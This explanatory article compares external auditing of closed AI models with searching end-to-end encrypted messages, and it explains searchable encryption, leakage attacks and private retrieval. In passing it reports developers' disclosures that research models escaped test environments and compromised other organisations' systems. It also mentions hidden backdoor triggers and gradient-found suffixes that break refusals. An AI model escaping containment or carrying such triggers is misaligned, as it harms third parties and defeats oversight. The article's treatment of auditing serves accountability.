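# Is auditing a closed AI model like searching encrypted messages?

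## What exactly is being compared?

End-to-end encryption is a way of sending data in which only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys, so the service carrying the data cannot read it. WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage all use it by default. A company that cannot read its users' messages also cannot search, sort or filter them in the ordinary way. Outside auditors of AI models face a restriction that looks much the same. The developers of the most capable models usually let auditors question a model but not examine its internal workings, and many auditors say they miss faults as a result.

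If the two situations are alike, auditors can borrow from a large body of work. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their fortunes, and cryptographers have since studied what people can compute from data they aren't allowed to see. Whether any of that work transfers to AI depends on the details of both cases, starting with who holds what in each.

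### One message from Alice to Bob

Suppose Alice sends Bob the message "the invoice is late". It travels from her phone to the messaging company's server, and from there to Bob's phone. On an ordinary service, her phone encrypts the message only for the trip to the server, as a web browser does when it shows a padlock. The server decrypts the message on arrival, so the company has the readable text. The company can index it for search, check it for spam or hand it to a court, and a thief could steal it.

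End-to-end encryption changes what the server holds. When Bob installs the app, his phone generates a secret key, which never leaves the phone, and a public key, which can encrypt a message but not decrypt it. His phone sends the public key to the server. Alice's phone fetches that key and uses it to turn her message into ciphertext, a string that looks random. Once her phone uploads the ciphertext, the server has the ciphertext, its length, and normally a record of who sent it to whom and when. The server passes the ciphertext to Bob's phone, which decrypts it with the secret key. Any copy the server keeps is still encrypted. Real systems such as Signal add steps, for example changing keys often so that a stolen key decrypts little, but the server ends up with the same things.

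*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) states that under end-to-end encryption, nobody except the sender and recipient may learn anything about a message's content, including its first letter or whether it contains a given word. In the mathematical version of this guarantee, someone who knows the message's length and has any realistic amount of computing power cannot guess any property of the text noticeably better than by chance. But a search has to determine whether a message contains a given word, such as "invoice".

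### What an AI developer keeps back

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text, computes a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next, picks one and repeats. Its weights are the billions of numbers, or trillions in the largest models, that it uses to compute these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. Gradients measure how much a chosen result, such as the probability of a forbidden answer, would change if a given weight or piece of the input changed slightly. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists weights, activations and gradients among a model's internals.

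Reasoning text belongs with them when the developer hides it. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and users generally see only a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic send the full working to programmers who build software on their models, but as ciphertext that only the developer can decrypt. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined this practice in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). The programmer's software stores the ciphertext and sends it back with the next request, because the developer's server does not always keep a record of the conversation. The developer literally encrypts this reasoning, whereas weights usually just sit on machines it controls. In both cases the developer is the key-holder, meaning the party able to read the protected thing, as Alice and Bob are for their messages.

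An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks and improves transparency by measuring models and methods against set criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for broader audits, in which outsiders verify a leading developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices as a company, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It reports that most outside assessments today rely on published information and on products that anyone can use.

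Outsiders therefore depend on what developers choose to disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported in 2026 that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credits the companies for disclosing this and points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

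### Four kinds of access

Software testers have long distinguished black-box from white-box testing. Casper and colleagues apply these terms to AI and add "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and runs a model. If a model refuses to explain how to make a certain toxin, for example, the auditor wants to know whether it is able to.

| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing the auditor can do |
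|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Put the request in several hundred different wordings and count the refusals |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate information as well, such as output probabilities or selected activations | See how much probability the model gave to a helpful opening word each time it refused |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients to examine and compute with | Use gradients to work out which extra characters, added to the request, would break the refusal |
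| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, conversations with staff | Check whether the developer removed material about the toxin before training |

An auditor can have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. In their tally of auditing techniques, copying is the only ability that such an auditor lacks.

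Researchers draw the boundaries between the grades differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count raw reasoning text as black-box access, even though users never see it. They also place ordinary fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can bring out dormant abilities, under grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues require at least the de facto white-box arrangement for it. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that an auditor "had grey-box access" unless they also know what the auditor could do.

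Charnock and colleagues then define three levels that combine access to the model with how much the developer tells the auditor. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The time auditors get also matters. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, yet two outside teams that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had less than a week.

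Auditors also have things to keep private, because test questions that a developer sees may end up in the next round of training, and the test then measures memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who queries a model through the developer's interface shows the developer every question in plain text. Bucknall and colleagues define the problem formally. Let P_D be the set of things the developer wants to keep private and R_A the set of things the auditor needs from the developer. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap. The problem is mutual when the developer also needs to know something the auditor wants to keep private.

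### Sharing an answer without sharing the data

Similar problems arise outside computing too. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of them. It uses the term "structured transparency" for the aim of allowing the wanted uses of information while preventing misuse. A system achieves this to the extent that it enforces a rule about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the count without learning how any individual voted. One of the paper's modern examples is end-to-end encryption, which lets a service deliver messages without reading them.

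There are three obstacles. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can reuse it or pass it on, with only the law or their reputation to stop them. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights, for example, could run the model indefinitely. The bundling problem is that the fact someone needs comes with others they don't need. A barman checking that a customer is old enough to drink sees the whole driving licence, because a date of birth cut out of the card proves nothing. People often deal with both problems by appointing an inspector who sees everything and reports only the verdict. This creates the recursive oversight problem, because the inspector then knows more than anyone else and someone has to watch the inspector. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues are hopeful that cryptographic tools can deal with bundling and recursive oversight in many cases, but they do not think anything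 will truly solve the copy problem.

How hard it is to keep data private from an intermediary depends on the intermediary's job. Delivery, such as relaying Alice's message, is easiest because encrypting the message is enough. Computing something for the data's owner, such as a film recommendation or a search of Bob's stored messages, is harder because the intermediary ordinarily needs to see the inputs. The hardest case is when the intermediary is supposed to learn something itself, such as a trend across many users or a single rare item in a large dataset. An audit seems closest to this case because its purpose is for the auditor to learn something.

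The auditor must also be able to trust the answer. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework to AI and adds an "edit problem", in which whoever stores information can alter it before sending it and the recipient cannot tell. For example, someone who receives an audited model may want proof that nobody has changed it since the audit.

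OpenMined, which writes open-source software for this kind of work, explained the idea to American senators in its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Guards at a venue can look for drugs by emptying every bag, or they can bring a dog that reacts only to drugs. The statement calls what the guards see while searching the bags "collateral information leakage", meaning whatever a party learns beyond the answer it was meant to receive. OpenMined also told the senators that an outside researcher could already, in principle, answer almost any statistical question about an AI system without seeing the system. OpenMined has an interest in that conclusion, and the claim doesn't cover non-statistical questions, such as which mechanism in a model's weights causes one odd behaviour.

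### Who has drawn the comparison

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between searching encrypted messages and auditing closed models, though several authors come close. The 2020 paper on structured transparency cites end-to-end encryption and separately proposes that auditors check the fairness of credit-scoring algorithms that lenders never publish, but it does not compare the two. Bluemke and colleagues show data privacy and AI governance side by side in a diagram, but they pair outside scrutiny of a model with federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. They mention end-to-end encryption as one item in a list of tools.

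A post on the forum LessWrong, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, comes closest in practice. Its design runs an openly available language model in a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read what runs there. The author proposes two uses for it. An AI company could store its customers' conversations in encrypted form that only the enclave can decrypt, and have the enclave report whether they contain an agreed kind of misuse. Or an outside auditor could install a question about the company itself, such as whether it trained on certain personal data, and receive one yes-or-no answer a week. The same equipment would therefore work for both reading protected user data and auditing a developer, though the author does not consider whether the two jobs would lose the same things without it.

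The blog post *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), by a self-described beginner in fully homomorphic encryption, says that AI safety "shares the same goals" as services that compute on customers' encrypted data. But it proposes encrypting the auditor's test questions, and it lists model internals among the things its approach still lacks. Other sources draw different parallels. Trask, Messing and colleagues hope that proof of a confidential test will one day be as easy to recognise as the browser padlock. ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability* compares frontier AI with encryption as a target of export controls, noting that the United States once classed strong encryption as a munition.

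### The analogy as four claims

A useful comparison with encryption has to involve more than keeping people out, since any locked filing cabinet does that. The comparison consists of four claims, each of which would have to be true of both encrypted messages and closed models.

1. A party without the key loses functions. The server that relayed "the invoice is late" cannot find it when Bob searches for "invoice", and an auditor who can only query a model cannot compute its gradients.
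2. The loss varies with the task. Delivering a message requires no reading. Counting a model's arithmetic mistakes requires only its outputs, whereas a hidden trigger that causes bad behaviour on one rare phrase may never come up among the questions an auditor thinks to ask.
3. The parties can regain part of what they lost, by computing on the data while it stays hidden or by moving the work to where the data is readable. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with ciphertext and return a result that only the key-holder can decrypt; alternatively, Bob's phone can do the searching. An auditor might send tests into an enclave that holds the weights, or go and work inside the company.
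4. Every such repair leaks something or needs trust in someone. By the strict standard that Knodel and colleagues set out, a server that finds out whether "invoice" occurs in a message has already learned too much. With enclaves the issue is trust: Trask, Messing and colleagues say that theirs protects both sides only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude.

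## What does a service lose when it cannot read what it stores?

Server-side search means searching stored content on the service's own computers. It conflicts with end-to-end encryption by definition, so better software would not help. Under the strict guarantee of Knodel and colleagues, the company carrying a message counts as an outsider, and having the ciphertext must not noticeably improve an outsider's guesses about the message. If one message in a hundred contains the word "invoice", anyone can be right about 99% of the time by always guessing that a message doesn't contain it. A server that answers Bob's search for "invoice" breaks the guarantee because it is right every time, since it has to know which messages contain the word in order to return the correct ones.

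Even if the word Bob typed is hidden, a server that sees two messages match the same query learns that they share a word, which reveals part of their content. (Searchable encryption accepts some leakage of this kind in exchange for a working search.) Encryption therefore stops the server from searching the messages, but Bob's own phone can still search them freely because Bob is an intended recipient.

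### An index of four messages

Search software rarely rereads every message when someone types a query. It prepares an index in advance, much like the one at the back of a book. Suppose Bob's account holds these four messages:

1. the invoice is late
2. pay the invoice today
3. lunch today
4. the train is late

The software splits each message into words and lists the messages in which each word occurs.

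| Word | Messages |
|---|---|
| the | 1, 2, 4 |
| invoice | 1, 2 |
| is | 1, 4 |
| late | 1, 4 |
| today | 2, 3 |
| pay | 2 |
| lunch | 3 |
| train | 4 |

When Bob searches for "invoice late", the software looks up the two rows and keeps the numbers that appear in both, in this case only message 1.

To build the table, the software had to find where each word began and ended and recognize repeated words. Ciphertext has no visible gaps between words. It also hides repeated words, because messaging apps encrypt each message with a fresh key. The word "invoice" in messages 1 and 2 becomes two unrelated strings, and even identical messages look different.

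Bob's phone could build the index and upload it, but the index gives away most of the content. Anyone with the table above can see that message 3 consists of "lunch" and "today". Replacing each word with a fixed code name would help only a little, because the server could guess that the code that appears in the most messages stands for "the".

### What else the server can no longer do

When Bob buys a new laptop, he can sign in to an ordinary email service and immediately search ten years of mail, because the index is on the server. With end-to-end encryption, the laptop first has to get the messages and the keys, then build its own index.

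A spam filter normally reads the text and links in each message and compares messages across accounts, so it can easily spot 10,000 copies of one advertisement. End-to-end encryption prevents both, because the service can't read the messages and each encrypted copy looks different. The service can still see that a day-old account has written to 10,000 strangers, so it can catch crude spam, but a sender who spreads messages out over time is harder to find.

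When a service cannot read the photos it stores, the phone has to do the text recognition that lets someone find a picture of a receipt by searching for the shop's name. Even expensive phones tend to leave this work until they are charging overnight, and cheap phones have much less computing power.

Some encrypted apps keep features that slightly breach the guarantee of end-to-end encryption. One is the link preview, which shows the headline and picture of a web page linked in a chat. Knodel and colleagues class previews as a technical violation of the guarantee because a third party processes the link to fetch them. Signal offers previews anyway and lets users turn them off. So the apps that people call end-to-end encrypted do not all meet the strict definition in every feature.

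### Reports of child abuse

The most disputed loss is the detection of child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, keeps a list of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images and videos. When a user uploads a picture to an unencrypted service, the server can check the picture's hash against the list. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. A server that holds only ciphertext cannot make this check because it has no readable picture to hash. American law requires companies to report abuse they become aware of, but not to search for it.

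The reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Meta started to make end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023, but more than half of the fall came from a change in counting. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms bundle reports about a single viral image or event, and only Meta did so. NCMEC's chief legal officer, Souras (2025), told a US House committee in *Testimony of Yiota Souras* that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents when unbundled, which is about 7 million below the 2023 total.

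Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents than the year before, even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for a change in which images Meta reports. Souras names Messenger's encryption as the most probable cause of this remaining fall. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) instead emphasized bundling, which it said contributed significantly to the drop in total reports. That is true of the total, but bundling can't explain the fall that remains after the adjustment.

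Other things were changing too. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less in 2024, which Souras calls inexplicable. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* shows that referrals about abuse material fell by about 24% worldwide between the first and second halves of that year, but they rose in 88 countries and territories and fell in 91. One would expect such uneven results if the cause was a single app that is popular in some countries and not in others, but they don't establish that it was, and NCMEC offers no definitive explanation for any particular place. The timing is also a little unclear. Souras says Meta completed the change in Messenger in the summer of 2024, but the Global Encryption Coalition (2026), a group that campaigns for encryption, described it as still under way in April 2026.

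The latest annual total was slightly higher, at 21.3 million reports for 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them, after finding suspected abuse material in data for training AI models. Reports of adults approaching children online for sexual purposes rose from about 546,000 to 1.4 million, after a 2024 law made companies report them. Without Amazon's reports and that increase, the total would have fallen by roughly another million. Meta remained the largest reporter, with nearly 11 million, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Some of Meta's reports came from increased scanning on Instagram, which temporarily flooded NCMEC with duplicates in mid-2025.

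The number of reports is a poor measure of crime. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) separates illegal incidents from those that platforms detect, those they report and those that give police something new to act on. Encryption directly affects detection, but its effect on the number of crimes is a separate question. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures don't measure how common abuse is or how many children suffer it. Reports also vary in usefulness. None of Amazon's 1.1 million reports gave police anything to act on, and only 48% of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique.

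In the European Union, the obstacle to scanning was legal. When EU privacy rules stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning messages in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption took effect, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. That exemption lapsed in April 2026. Reports evidently fall sharply when platforms stop looking, whatever the reason. This makes the encryption explanation for Facebook quite believable, though it doesn't show how much of the 7 million each cause accounts for.

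Counting lost investigations would be more informative than counting lost reports. IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents* quotes an internal Meta document estimating that the company would have been unable to volunteer data to police in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. These figures count cases rather than reports, but they are one company's estimates, quoted in a lawsuit against it.

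### Searching on the user's own device

Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, can search senders and subject lines on its servers because it does not end-to-end encrypt them. To search message bodies, it relies on the user's browser. If Bob turns on content search, his browser downloads his messages, decrypts them, builds an index like the one above and stores it encrypted on his computer. Later searches run there, and Proton never learns what he looked for. The first indexing can take a long time for a large mailbox. Bob has to repeat it in every browser he uses, and if the browser runs short of storage, the oldest messages drop out of the index.

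Signal works similarly but with less waiting, because the messages are already on the phone. It adds each one to a local index as it arrives, so a search covers only the messages stored on that device. For years a newly linked computer started with an empty history. In 2025 Signal began offering to copy old messages from the phone, along with the last 45 days of photos and other media. Someone who loses the phone and has no backup loses the messages and the ability to search them.

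Within those limits, Bob gets back nearly all of what he wanted from search, but the company doesn't. Searching any single phone can't show which accounts received the same fraudulent message last week, because each phone holds only its owner's conversations.

### Reports that the server can check

Bob can always show the company a message that Alice sent him, since his phone has the readable text. But he could also make one up. Message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted chats in Messenger, lets the company tell the difference. In slightly simplified form it works like this:

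1. Alice's phone picks a random key k and computes a tag T = H(k, M) from her message M. H is a function that turns its inputs into a short code. The tag reveals nothing about M to anyone without k, and nobody can find a different message and key that produce the same tag.
2. The phone encrypts M and k together for Bob, then sends the server the ciphertext and T.
3. The server computes a second tag, R = H(s, T, sender, recipient, time), where s is a secret key that only the server has. It passes the ciphertext and both tags to Bob.
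4. Bob's phone decrypts M and k and checks that H(k, M) equals T. If it doesn't, the phone discards the message, which stops Alice from sending something that Bob could read but not report.
5. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends M, k and both tags to the server. The server recomputes the tags, and if they match, Alice's account sent exactly those words.

The server learns nothing about M until Bob decides to report it. Franking does take away some of Alice's deniability, the property that nobody can prove who wrote a given message. Knodel and colleagues list deniability among the extra properties that people expect of encrypted messaging. Bob can prove to the company that Alice wrote M, though not to anyone else, because only the company has s.

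The details of franking are easy to get wrong. In 2018 the cryptographer Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender on Facebook's system could prepare an abusive picture so that the recipient saw it but could report only a harmless one. Facebook fixed that flaw, but franking has a larger limit that no repair can remove. It works only if someone in the conversation objects, so it helps a teenager who receives threats but does nothing about two adults who willingly exchange abuse images.

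### Metadata

The server also keeps its record of who wrote to whom and when, along with whatever users do outside their private chats. Meta told Grassley that it combines dozens of such signals, such as whether teenagers block or report an adult. In 2025 it flagged more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts as potentially suspicious and restricted their contact with teenagers. Meta sent far fewer reports to NCMEC, 11 million. A pattern of contacts can justify keeping an account away from children, but it seldom shows what anyone said or sent.

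Encrypted services can still produce many reports. WhatsApp has encrypted messages by default since 2016, yet NCMEC ranks it among the three platforms that reported most in 2024. WhatsApp can scan profile and group photos, which it does not end-to-end encrypt, and it receives the messages that users report.

### What AI features changed

A phone can search text easily. Summarising 300 unread messages in a group chat, or answering a question about them, takes a language model, and the best models are far too large for a phone. Knodel and colleagues report that Apple's main on-device language model had about three billion weights, while commercial assistants have up to trillions. Designers of such features have traditionally had to either send readable messages to a server, which brings back many of the risks that encryption removed, or limit the feature to what the phone can manage.

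Encryption does not prevent the first option. It protects a message on the way to Bob's phone, but after that the app can forward a readable copy anywhere, perhaps without Bob noticing. Alice may not have agreed to this either. Knodel and colleagues therefore recommend that AI features run on the device where possible and stay off until users turn them on. If the work has to happen elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the messages, and a user's messages should be used only to fulfill that user's requests.

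Apple and Meta have since built a third option, using secure enclaves. Apple Intelligence, introduced in late 2024, handles simple requests on the phone and sends harder ones to enclaves in Apple's data centres. It can also pass some requests to ChatGPT, and by default it asks the user each time. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a similar system for WhatsApp. Using it is optional, and people in a sensitive chat can block AI features there. In May 2026 Meta launched a full chatbot on the system. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports Meta's claim that even it cannot see these conversations, and adds that they disappear by default when the session ends. Meta also plans a "Side Chat" that would use the same enclaves to help users with their conversations.

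Enclaves hide the messages from the company's staff if the hardware works as intended. Knodel and Fábrega (2025), in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?*, argue that this still falls short of end-to-end encryption. An enclave's security depends on the chip's design and on everyone who made and installed it, and researchers keep finding flaws in such chips. Widely used ciphers rest instead on mathematical problems that have withstood decades of attack. Knodel and Fábrega accept that enclaves are a large improvement on ordinary servers. They consider homomorphic encryption compatible with end-to-end encryption but too slow for large models.

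Meta has taken opposite approaches to encryption on WhatsApp and Instagram. In November 2026 WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, promised more AI features while keeping personal messages and calls end-to-end encrypted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026). Instagram had dropped its optional end-to-end encryption on 8 May, which lets Meta read direct messages again, including photos and voice notes. Gioino's *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (2026) reports that TikTok does not plan to introduce it. Meta said it dropped the Instagram option because very few people had turned it on. Open Terms Archive's *Built to fail* replies that the setting was off by default and available only in some regions, so low use is weak evidence of how many people wanted it.

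## How much searching can cryptography restore?

A company can search data it cannot decrypt, though people often say otherwise, and this has been possible for more than 25 years. Song, Wagner and Perrig (2000), in *Practical Techniques for Searches on Encrypted Data*, showed how a mail server could find every email containing the word "urgent" without learning the text of the emails or the word it was looking for. The server needs help from the user's device for each search, and in the schemes fast enough for large archives, it learns something from the results. Slower methods can hide the results too.

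### Hiding a test inside the ciphertext

Song and colleagues' main method uses no index. It hides a small test in every encrypted word, which only someone with the right token can run. The method relies on XOR, a way of combining two strings of bits so that combining the result with either string gives back the other. For each word in a message, Bob's phone does the following:

1. It encrypts the word, say "invoice", with a secret key to get a string X. The same word always produces the same X.
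2. It computes a second key, k, from the first part of X and another secret. (It uses only the first part so that it can recompute k when it decrypts the message.)
3. It generates a random-looking string S for this position in the text and computes a short check value F(k, S).
4. It joins S to the check value, XORs the pair with X and uploads the result.

Because S is different at every position, two copies of "invoice" look unrelated on the server. To search for the word, Bob's phone sends a token consisting of X and k. The server XORs X with each stored word. Where the word was "invoice", this leaves S followed by F(k, S), so the server can compute F(k, S) from the first part and confirm that it matches the second. Any other word leaves gibberish, which passes this check only by chance. If F(k, S) is 20 bits long, searching a million words gives about one false match, which Bob's phone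 discards after decrypting it.

The drawback is speed, since the server has to test every word of every message.

### An encrypted index

Curtmola, Garay and colleagues (2006), in *Searchable Symmetric Encryption*, cut the server's work so that it depends on the number of matches instead of the size of the archive. Bob's phone first builds an ordinary index, like the earlier table of four messages in which "invoice" pointed to messages 1 and 2. Then it disguises the index:

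1. It breaks each row into single entries, so "invoice" has one entry for message 1 and one for message 2.
2. It encrypts every entry under a separate key and scatters the entries for all words through one long array in random order. Each entry also contains the position and key of the next entry for the same word.
3. In a second table, it stores the position and key of each word's first entry. It uses the word and its own secret keys to compute where to put this information and how to mask it.
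4. It fills the unused slots with random data, so that the server cannot count the different words.

The token for "invoice" contains the address in the second table and the value that removes the mask. With these, the server can decrypt the first entry in the chain, which gives it message 1 and what it needs to reach the next entry. It continues this way to the end of the chain, then sends the two encrypted messages to Bob's phone, which decrypts them.

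Before the first search, the server knows little more than the number of messages and their total size. Each search then leaks which messages it returns (the access pattern) and whether it is for the same word as an earlier search (the search pattern). Curtmola and colleagues define a scheme as secure if the server learns nothing beyond this permitted leakage. More exactly, suppose two users have different messages and make different searches, but the permitted leakage is identical. A server that receives one user's index and tokens must be unable to tell whose they are noticeably better than by chance. A proof of security in this sense does not show how much an attacker can work out from the permitted leakage itself.

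*Aspire* (2026) reports that cloud storage systems such as Amazon Web Services and MongoDB widely rely on searchable encryption. A hospital, for example, can look up a patient's number in a database whose host never has the key. Signal and Proton, as described earlier, search message text on the user's device instead.

### What four searches give away

Suppose Bob makes four searches of his four messages this week. The server sees only the tokens and the message numbers:

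| Day | Token | Messages returned |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9f2 | 1, 2 |
| Tuesday | c07 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Wednesday | 9f2 | 1, 2 |
| Thursday | 51b | 2, 3 |

The server can tell immediately that Bob searched for the same word on Monday and Wednesday. Suppose it also has good statistics about Bob's kind of mail, including how many messages contain each word and each pair of words. Only "the" occurs in three messages, so c07 must be "the". Four words occur in two messages: "invoice", "is", "late" and "today". Thursday's token returned two messages, only one of which contains "the", and only "today" fits that pattern. Monday's token returned two messages that both contain "the", one of which also contains "today", so it must be "invoice". The server has now identified every search and several words in messages it cannot decrypt.

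It would have had more trouble telling "is" and "late" apart, because they occur in exactly the same messages. Some defences create more of these ties by adding false matches until several words return the same list. The user's device then discards the extra messages.

A server that can send Bob messages can work out what he searches for without statistics. The index contains eight words, and three planted messages are enough to tell them apart. The first contains "the", "invoice", "is" and "late", the second contains "the", "invoice", "today" and "pay", and the third contains "the", "is", "today" and "lunch". Once Bob's phone has indexed them, a search that returns the first two but not the third must be for "invoice". Each additional planted message doubles the number of words the server can distinguish, so eleven messages would cover a vocabulary of about 2,000. Email is especially exposed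 to this attack because anyone can write to Bob.

### How well the attacks work

The first systematic test of passive attacks, which only watch, produced an alarming number. Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, used 30,109 emails from the sent folders of employees at Enron, an energy company whose mail American regulators had published. They simulated 150 searches for words drawn from the 1,500 most common, after removing 200 such as "the" and "from". The attacker knew what share of the emails contained each pair of words. A program then tried different ways of matching words to searches, and looked for the one that minimised

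Σ (observed overlap of searches i and j − expected overlap of the words assigned to them)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of searches. It identified nearly 80% of the searches without knowing any of them in advance, and no run took more than 14 hours on a desktop computer.

But the attacker's statistics came from the same emails that the imaginary user was searching. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Searchable Encryption* (Cash, Grubbs and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test with statistics from separate emails, and the attack identified nothing. The paper also presented a better attack, the Count attack, which uses much the same reasoning as the server in Bob's case. It finds words with a unique number of matches and uses them to identify the rest. It works very well if the attacker already has all of the user's documents.

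*Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz, 2020) tested attackers who knew fewer of the documents. The original Count attack recovered 40% of searches when the attacker knew 80% of the documents, but none at 75%. A revised version recovered 40% of searches when the attacker knew 75%. It is hard to see how anyone could obtain three quarters of a mailbox that exists only in encrypted form. Even when the attacker knew every document, both the Islam and Count attacks failed completely on searches for words found in fewer than 20 emails. Many of the things people look for, such as a surname or an order number, appear in so few emails.

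Blackstone and colleagues then built stronger attacks, one of which could recover at least a fifth of searches for common words from only 5% of the documents. They concluded that the attacks were practical in one setting, where users search for common words and the scheme reveals both which documents match and how large they are. Moataz had some commercial interest in a reassuring answer because he worked for Aroki Systems, an encrypted-search company that MongoDB later bought, but the paper's new attacks make the technology look less secure.

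More recent work is less reassuring, because the attacker no longer needs the user's own documents. In *Query Recovery from Easy to Hard*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker only similar material, such as old leaked files or a colleague's mail, and estimates of how often people search for each word. Their Jigsaw attack first guesses the most distinctive searches, checks those guesses against the overlaps between results, and then uses them to identify the other searches. It recovered about 90% of searches in each of three collections: Enron's emails, a software project's mailing list and Wikipedia.

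Two common defences helped only partly in the Enron tests. Padding adds false matches to round up the number of results. Even when the number was rounded up to the next thousand, Jigsaw recovered about 60%. The other defence returns each wrong document with a probability of 5% and occasionally leaves out a right one, but Jigsaw still recovered about 85%. In *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (2025), an adapted version of Jigsaw again reached about 90%, even though the attacker observed a changing database only intermittently.

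All these figures depend on how closely the attacker's material resembles the user's, and on how much data they can compare. *Revisiting the attacker's knowledge in inference attacks against Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2025) estimates from the Enron emails that an index must hold no more than 218 documents to keep one leading attack below 5% accuracy. A mailbox of 30,109 emails would need 139 such indexes. It seems safest for a company with a large archive of fairly ordinary text to assume that a determined host could identify most searches for common words. Someone who occasionally looks up rare words in a small private collection reveals much less.

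Oblivious RAM can hide which documents match a search by having the user's device re-encrypt and move stored items whenever it reads them. This takes more computation and usually several exchanges with the server. It may also leave the total size of the results visible, and Blackstone and colleagues found that the size alone was sometimes enough to identify a search.

### Fetching an entry without revealing which

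Private information retrieval also hides which item someone fetches. It was designed for databases the server can read, such as a public directory, where the only secret is what the user looked up. But it works just as well on encrypted entries.

Suppose a server holds the digits 3, 7, 2 and 5, and Bob wants the second. He could send the list 0, 1, 0, 0 and ask the server to multiply each digit by the number in the same position and add up the results: 3×0 + 7×1 + 2×0 + 5×0 = 7. To hide his choice, his phone encrypts each number in the list separately. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting list as an encrypted selection vector. The server then has to multiply and add without decrypting it.

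A toy version of an encryption scheme invented by Oded Regev shows how it can. The scheme keeps only the last three digits of every result. Bob's secret key is 37. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, his phone picks a random number a and computes b = 37a + 100 × (the 0 or 1) + a small random error. It sends only a and b.

| Server's digit | Bob's number | a | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 412 | +1 | 245 |
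| 7 | 1 | 86 | −1 | 281 |
| 2 | 0 | 903 | +2 | 413 |
| 5 | 0 | 540 | −1 | 979 |

The server multiplies each a by its digit and adds the results, which gives 344. It does the same with the b column and gets 423. Bob's phone subtracts 37 × 344 from 423 and gets 695, which it rounds to 700, so the digit is 7. The errors added up to −5 and disappeared in the rounding, but a total beyond 50 in either direction would have given Bob a wrong digit. Anyone could guess a key as short as 37. Real schemes use around a thousand secret numbers instead of one, and the errors then make it extremely hard to work out the key from the a's and b's.

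The server had to process all four digits because, as Curtmola and colleagues point out, skipping the last one would have revealed that Bob didn't want it. The basic scheme therefore needs a billion steps to fetch one entry from a database of a billion.

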